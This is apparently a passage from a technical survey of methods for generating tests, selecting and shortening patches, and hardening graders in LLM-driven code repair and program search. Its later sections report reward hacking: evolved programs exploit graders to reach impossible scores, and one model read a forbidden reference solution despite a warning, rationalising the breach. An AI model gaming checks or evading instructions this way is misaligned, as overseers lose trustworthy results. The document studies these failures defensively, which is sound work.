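CoCoEvo scores each test on confidence and discrimination. Discrimination depends on the share of programs that pass the test. It is 1 if half of them pass, 0.47 if nine out of ten pass, and 0 if all or none do. CoCoEvo keeps the tests that no other test outscores on both measures, then drops those with below-average confidence.

Li and colleagues compared methods on 80 LeetCode problems, using four models from 2024. Each method could make 100 calls to write or repair code. They then scored the final program on an average of 644 tests per problem, none of which the search had used.

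| Method | GPT-4o mini | Qwen2.5-Coder | Llama 3.1 70B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice among independent attempts | 35.3% | 44.0% | 32.0% | 69.0% |
| Attempt that passes most generated tests | 37.5% | 44.5% | 31.0% | 68.3% |
| Repair from generated tests (Self-Repair) | 33.0% | 42.0% | 29.3% | 60.8% |
| Agreement between programs and tests (CodeT) | 46.3% | 47.5% | 41.3% | 72.5% |
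| CoCoEvo | 49.8% | 55.8% | 45.0% | 76.3% |

*Share of problems solved*

Self-Repair, which revises programs using unchecked tests, did worse than choosing an attempt at random with all four models. Reflexion, a similar method in which the model reflects on each failure before revising, beat a random choice with two models and did worse with the other two. CoCoEvo did best with all four. With Qwen, CoCoEvo solved 51.8% when the tests did not evolve, and evolving them added 4 percentage points.

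The choice of score for the tests mattered even more. Rewarding a test for failing many programs favours hard tests, which should expose more mistakes, but it also favours tests with the wrong expected output, because they fail nearly every program. When Li and colleagues tried this score with Qwen, wrong tests came to dominate and success fell to 37.0%, below the 44.0% from a random attempt. CoCoEvo may still have a milder form of this problem, because the accuracy of its tests peaked in the second round and then declined slightly.

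### Training a model to write tests

Qwen 3.5 35B did worse on repository issues when it revised patches using its own tests. Tao and colleagues therefore trained one copy of the model to write tests and another to repair code. They first trained the test writer to imitate 5,000 recorded runs by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, then used reinforcement learning to reward tests that distinguished correct patches from wrong ones.

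| Result | Reward |
|---|---|
| No valid test submitted | −0.2 |
| Test passes on the buggy code or fails on the developers' fix | 0 |
| Test is right on both, but its balanced accuracy is below 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Right on both, with balanced accuracy from 0.8 to just under 1 | 0.5 |
| Right on both, with balanced accuracy of 1 | 1 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of correct patches that pass the test and the share of wrong patches that fail it. Each test was run on up to eight patches. For example, if three of four correct patches pass and all four wrong ones fail, balanced accuracy is 0.875 and the reward is 0.5. A test that checks only the easiest case gets a lower reward, because wrong patches pass it too.

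Before training, 22.2% of Qwen's tests failed on the buggy code and passed on the developers' fix. This rose to 39.6% after imitation and 62.2% after reinforcement learning. The better tests also led to better patches on SWE-bench Verified, as measured by the hidden tests.

| Tests used for revision | Original repair model | Trained repair model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.2% | 68.3% |
| From the untrained test writer | 57.3% | 64.6% |
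| From the trained test writer | 64.1% | 72.6% |

Even the trained repair model did worse with bad tests than with none. Training it to repair code had already raised its success rate by 7.1 points without any tests, and good tests added another 4.3 points. Revision took an average of 13 extra steps on the issues that needed it, not counting the work of writing the test. The runs without tests did not get the same amount of computation.

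Training is the more demanding part because it needs many issues with known fixes and a collection of patches already labelled right or wrong. The test writer was trained only on Python, and its skill carried over unevenly to other programming languages, with a success rate of 66.7% on Rust but 2.4% on Java.

### When the patch and the test share a mistake

Tao and colleagues give an example in which a patch and its test share a mistake. A bug occurs only when a list is empty, but the agent fixes the function for ordinary lists and tests it only on an ordinary list, so the test passes and the bug remains.

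This is why their system never shows the patch to the agent that writes the test. The separation caught a real mistake in a Django issue, where the argument `real_apps` had to be a set. The code below is simplified.

```python
# First patch: an empty list counts as false, so Python skips the check
if real_apps:
    assert isinstance(real_apps, set)

# Revised patch
if real_apps is not None:
    assert isinstance(real_apps, set)
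```

The generated test passed in an empty list and expected an error. The first patch failed this test, and the revised one passed.

Freezing the test stops the repair agent from weakening it, but also from correcting it when it is wrong, and such corrections helped most in TDD-Agent. Tao and colleagues allow for this by letting the agent submit a patch that still fails the test if the agent considers the test wrong.

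Separate agents can still misread an issue in the same way, especially if they run on the same model. A different model might make different mistakes, but the evidence for this is limited. GPT-5.6's tests helped Qwen, but they were far more accurate than Qwen's own. Comparing equally accurate tests from the same model and a different one would show whether using a different model helps in itself. Hiding the test code from the repair model brought no clear benefit in Ahmed and colleagues' experiment.

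### Better selection

Even good tests become less informative once a search has used them many times. One remedy is to divide the tests into three sets, using the first to guide the search, the second to choose the final patch and the third to measure its quality.

Suppose a developer has 60 tests and uses 30 to guide the search, which produces eight patches that pass all 30. The developer runs the eight patches on 15 of the other 30 tests and keeps the one that passes the most. The developer then runs that patch once on the last 15 tests and reports the result.

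The second set becomes less reliable with repeated use. If the developer repeats the search five times and compares eight patches each time, 40 patches could pass those 15 tests by luck. The table gives the probability that at least one bad patch passes them all, assuming that the tests use random inputs and the patches fail independently.

| Bad patches compared on the second set | Each wrong on 10% of inputs | Each wrong on 30% of inputs |
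|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 0.5% |
| 8 | 84% | 4% |
| 40 | over 99% | 17% |
| 200 | over 99% | 61% |

With eight patches, the second set of tests will probably reject all those that are wrong on 30% of inputs. It will more likely than not accept at least one such patch if the search produces 200. The set becomes less effective even faster if the model is shown which of its tests failed, because the results then help guide the search.

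The third set avoids this problem because the developer tests only one patch on it. But if that patch does badly and the developer tries another, they are using the third set to choose patches too, and they need new tests to get an unbiased result.

Splitting the tests also leaves less evidence for each purpose. A patch that passes 15 random tests could still be wrong on as many as 18% of inputs, at 95% confidence. With 60 tests, the limit would be about 5%. The 30 tests withheld from the search also can't guide it. Many repository issues have too few tests to split. Issues in SWE-bench Verified, for example, have an average of three tests for the requested behaviour.

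Machine-learning competitions usually have enough data to hold some out. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Meta that evolves programs for them. The system gives the programs 80% of the labelled data for training, uses 10% to guide the search and reserves 10% for choosing the final program, which is then scored on the competition's own test data. The agents see each program's score but never the labels used to calculate it, and the system calculates the score in a separate container, which makes tampering harder.

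Earlier work found that choosing final programs by their test scores would have raised a similar system's medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points. Nobody can do this in practice, but it shows how much a search can lose by choosing the wrong final program. AIRA2 ranked above 81.5% of competitors on average after 24 hours and above 83.1% after 72, so the longer search did not make its final programs worse.

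Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that noise in the scores, rather than memorised data, caused most of the apparent overfitting in earlier systems. Those systems could score each program on a different random split of the data, so a program might win because its split was easy. AIRA2 uses the same split for every program. If their explanation is right, consistent scoring may have helped more than the separate set for choosing the winner. The drawback is that a fifth of the labelled data is not available for training.

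Another way to choose a patch is to look for agreement among independently written ones. CodeT groups programs that pass the same generated tests, then scores each group by multiplying its size by the number of tests passed. In the CoCoEvo experiment, this solved 3.5 to 11 percentage points more problems than choosing at random, whereas counting passed tests alone changed the result by −1 to +2.3 points. MBR-Exec compares the programs' outputs on generated inputs, so it can work even if the expected outputs are wrong. It solved 6.8 points more problems than random choice with Llama, but the change was only −1.5 to +1 points with the other models.

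Selecting a patch by agreement requires many complete attempts, and it fails when the most common answer is wrong. Agreement is also weaker evidence of correctness in an evolving population than among separately written programs, since descendants of one program may give the same answer because they inherited the same code.

MineValiCoder adds a rule for rejecting programs that may have overfitted. It scores programs and tests together, giving more weight to tests that high-scoring programs pass. It then discards any program that fails a test scoring higher than one it passes. This can remove a program that passes only dubious tests, but also a correct program if most of the others share a mistake and a wrong test has gained a high score.

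If none of the tests run the lines a patch changed, passing them is not evidence that those lines work. Measuring coverage can detect this problem, so Ahmed and colleagues included coverage of the changed lines in their reward. The check takes little work, but high coverage is not evidence that a patch is correct.

CoCoEvo gives an example with a one-line program. The task is to find the number that was added to every element of one list to produce another. The second list may be in a different order.

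```python
def added_integer(first, second):
    return second[0] - first[0]
```

Once the tests have run every line, CoCoEvo prompts for untested boundary cases, because a function can have full coverage and still be wrong. For example, one function returns 2 when given [1, 2, 3] and [3, 2, 1], although the correct answer is 0. Any test runs the whole function, so coverage is 100% whether or not a test catches this bug.

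### Better patches

Language models often change more code than a fix requires. In *Refine After Generation*, Luo, Keung and colleagues (2026) examined successful patches from 28 repair systems on SWE-bench Verified. The median system's patches added and deleted 122% more lines than the developers' fixes.

Systems that revised their patches changed an average of 406% more lines than the developers did, compared with 96% more for systems that did not revise. The systems also differed in other ways, so revision may not have caused the difference in size. Telling the model to keep its patch small was not associated with smaller patches.

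RECAP shortens a patch after another system has written it. It uses a 27-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 model trained on pairs of long and short patches. The model takes the issue, the relevant code and the patch as input, then writes a shorter version. In one case, it replaced four nearly identical blocks for handling connection settings with a single loop.

The simplest version of RECAP shortens every patch without running tests. Luo and colleagues applied it to patches from four older systems, then used the benchmark's hidden tests to count how many patches went from failing to passing and how many went from passing to failing.

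| System that wrote the patch | Solved before | Became right | Became wrong | Solved after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentless | 254 | 31 | 27 | 258 |
| SWE-agent | 333 | 43 | 19 | 357 |
| Moatless | 354 | 24 | 28 | 350 |
| OpenHands | 359 | 23 | 19 | 363 |

The number of correct patches rose by 28 overall, but 93 correct patches became wrong, about 7% of those that had passed. The average patch went from changing 242% more lines than the developers' fix to changing 4% more.

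Luo and colleagues suggest that many of the 121 newly correct patches had failed because of unnecessary edits. But RECAP also has a newer model re-examine the issue, and that model may have found a better fix in some cases. Having the same model revise each patch without trying to shorten it would help separate these explanations.

Two other versions decide when to keep the shorter patch. One uses a language model to judge whether shortening is safe, and it fixed 107 incorrect patches but broke 74 correct ones. The other runs tests and restores the original patch if the shorter one fails. It fixed 115 patches and broke none, but it ran the benchmark's own tests, so it could not lose a solved issue. This result is therefore not evidence that it would be safe with ordinary visible tests.

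Shortening patches requires a model trained to keep the fix intact. Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted to do the same job, lost 29 to 44 solved issues per system. The Qwen model also lost 60 to 74 on three of the four systems when Luo and colleagues left out the second stage of training, which taught it to prefer the developers' patch to longer versions it had written.

A short patch is easier to review, but it isn't necessarily more general. A special case for the year 1900 takes two lines, and the full leap-year rule may take more. Smith and colleagues found no improvement on held-out tests when they trimmed GenProg's patches. RECAP may therefore be more useful for removing unrelated changes than for correcting a fix that is too narrow.

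### Better grading

A grader should check that an output is complete and valid before it gives a score. In the transaction-scheduling problem, one line would prevent programs from skipping work, assuming the transactions have the numbers 0 to 99:

```python
def valid(schedule):
    return sorted(schedule) == list(range(100))    # each transaction exactly once
```

Similarly, the cache grader could count the entries a program keeps, and the Cloudcast grader could look up the real prices itself. These checks take little computing time, but someone has to think of them.

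A grader can also reject impossible scores. In the problem of packing 26 circles into a unit square, the circles' combined area cannot exceed the area of the square, which limits the score, the sum of their radii, to about 2.88. Any program that scores more than 3 must have exploited the grader. The grader can apply this rule without knowing how an exploit works, but the rule misses exploits that produce believable scores.

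Running the best programs through a second grader can catch some of these exploits. The second grader should be separate code based on the task description, because a copy of the first would have the same flaws. Re-running only the best programs takes little compute, and Oved and colleagues' audits did something similar. But by then exploits may have filled the population, leaving no good program to fall back on.

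Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026), in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, try to stop this earlier. In their system, Vesper, a second agent reads each program after scoring and decides whether it solves the problem or exploits the grader. Vesper does not allow programs flagged as exploits to become parents.

Vesper was tested on circle packing with two OpenAI models. All screening used the smaller model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini. Each setting had two runs, with a budget of 40 million tokens. In some settings, the agents could search a database of earlier attempts.

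| Model writing the programs | Database | Screening | Programs per run | Flagged | Best valid score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | No | Yes | 338 | 7.8% | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | No | No | 452 | – | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Yes | Yes | 568 | 16.6% | 2.63110 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Yes | No | 742 | – | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | No | Yes | 101 | 0% | 2.62721 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | No | No | 110 | – | 2.63586 |
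| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | Yes | Yes | 87 | 0% | 2.61232 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | Yes | No | 90 | – | 2.63598 |

Without screening, the larger model's highest raw scores exceeded 10 billion. Excluding scores above 3 was enough to recover a valid program as good as any found with screening. With the larger model, the runs with screening also produced about a quarter fewer programs, probably because the second agent used part of the budget.

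Ishibashi and colleagues do not report how many flagged programs were legitimate or how many exploits the screening missed, so its error rates are unknown. Rejecting good programs could slow the search, and missing an exploit could let it become a parent. Screening may be more useful on problems with no simple limit on the score, but this experiment did not include any such problem.

They conclude that more capable models exploit graders more often, but two models are too few to establish a trend. The smaller model was also checking its own work, although it produced no impossible scores in the runs without screening, which suggests that it did exploit the grader less.

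### Telling the model not to cheat

The easiest remedy to apply is an instruction in the prompt. In Roth and colleagues' experiment, a general warning roughly halved how often four of the five models opened the solutions or tests, and more specific warnings nearly ended it.

Even a fairly specific warning leaves room for interpretation. In one run, the prompt told Claude Opus 5 not to exploit an information leak. When the model found that its approach to cracking an archive's password would take hours, it read the reference solution, reasoning that learning the method was different from taking the answer.

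Halving the exploit rate may not protect a long search. If each attempt has an independent 0.8% chance of producing an exploit, 500 attempts have a 98% chance of producing at least one, and halving the rate to 0.4% only lowers that to 87%. An instruction is easy to include, but the grader still needs its own checks.

### Remedies and the failures they address

| Remedy | Failure it addresses | Effect on held-out results |
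|---|---|---|
| Working out expected outputs twice | Slips in generated tests | +5.5 points on HumanEval, for the module that includes it |
| Evolving tests with programs | Wrong or uninformative tests | +4 points with Qwen2.5-Coder |
| Training a test writer | Wrong or uninformative tests | Turned a 3.9-point loss into a 2.9-point gain for the original Qwen repair model |
| Separate agents for patches and tests | A mistake shared by both | Not measured separately |
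| Hiding test code from the model | Copying expected values into the code | No clear benefit |
| Three sets of tests | Choosing a patch that fits the guiding tests by luck | Tested in machine-learning competitions, never on repository patches |
| Agreement between programs | One-off mistakes | +3.5 to +11 points with CodeT |
| Coverage of changed lines | Tests that never run the new code | Tested only as part of a larger reward |
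| Shortening every patch | Unnecessary changes | 121 patches became right and 93 became wrong |
| Shortening with a test check | Damage from shortening | **Never tested:** the same tests chose and judged the patches |
| Completeness and validity checks | Skipped work and false outputs | **Never tested**, though audits confirm that they remove known exploits |
| Second grader for winners | Flaws in the first grader | **Never tested**, apart from audits of known exploits |
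| Screening before reproduction | Exploits that become parents | **Never tested**, and error rates unknown |
| Instructions not to cheat | Deliberate shortcuts | **Never tested:** the study measured access to forbidden files |
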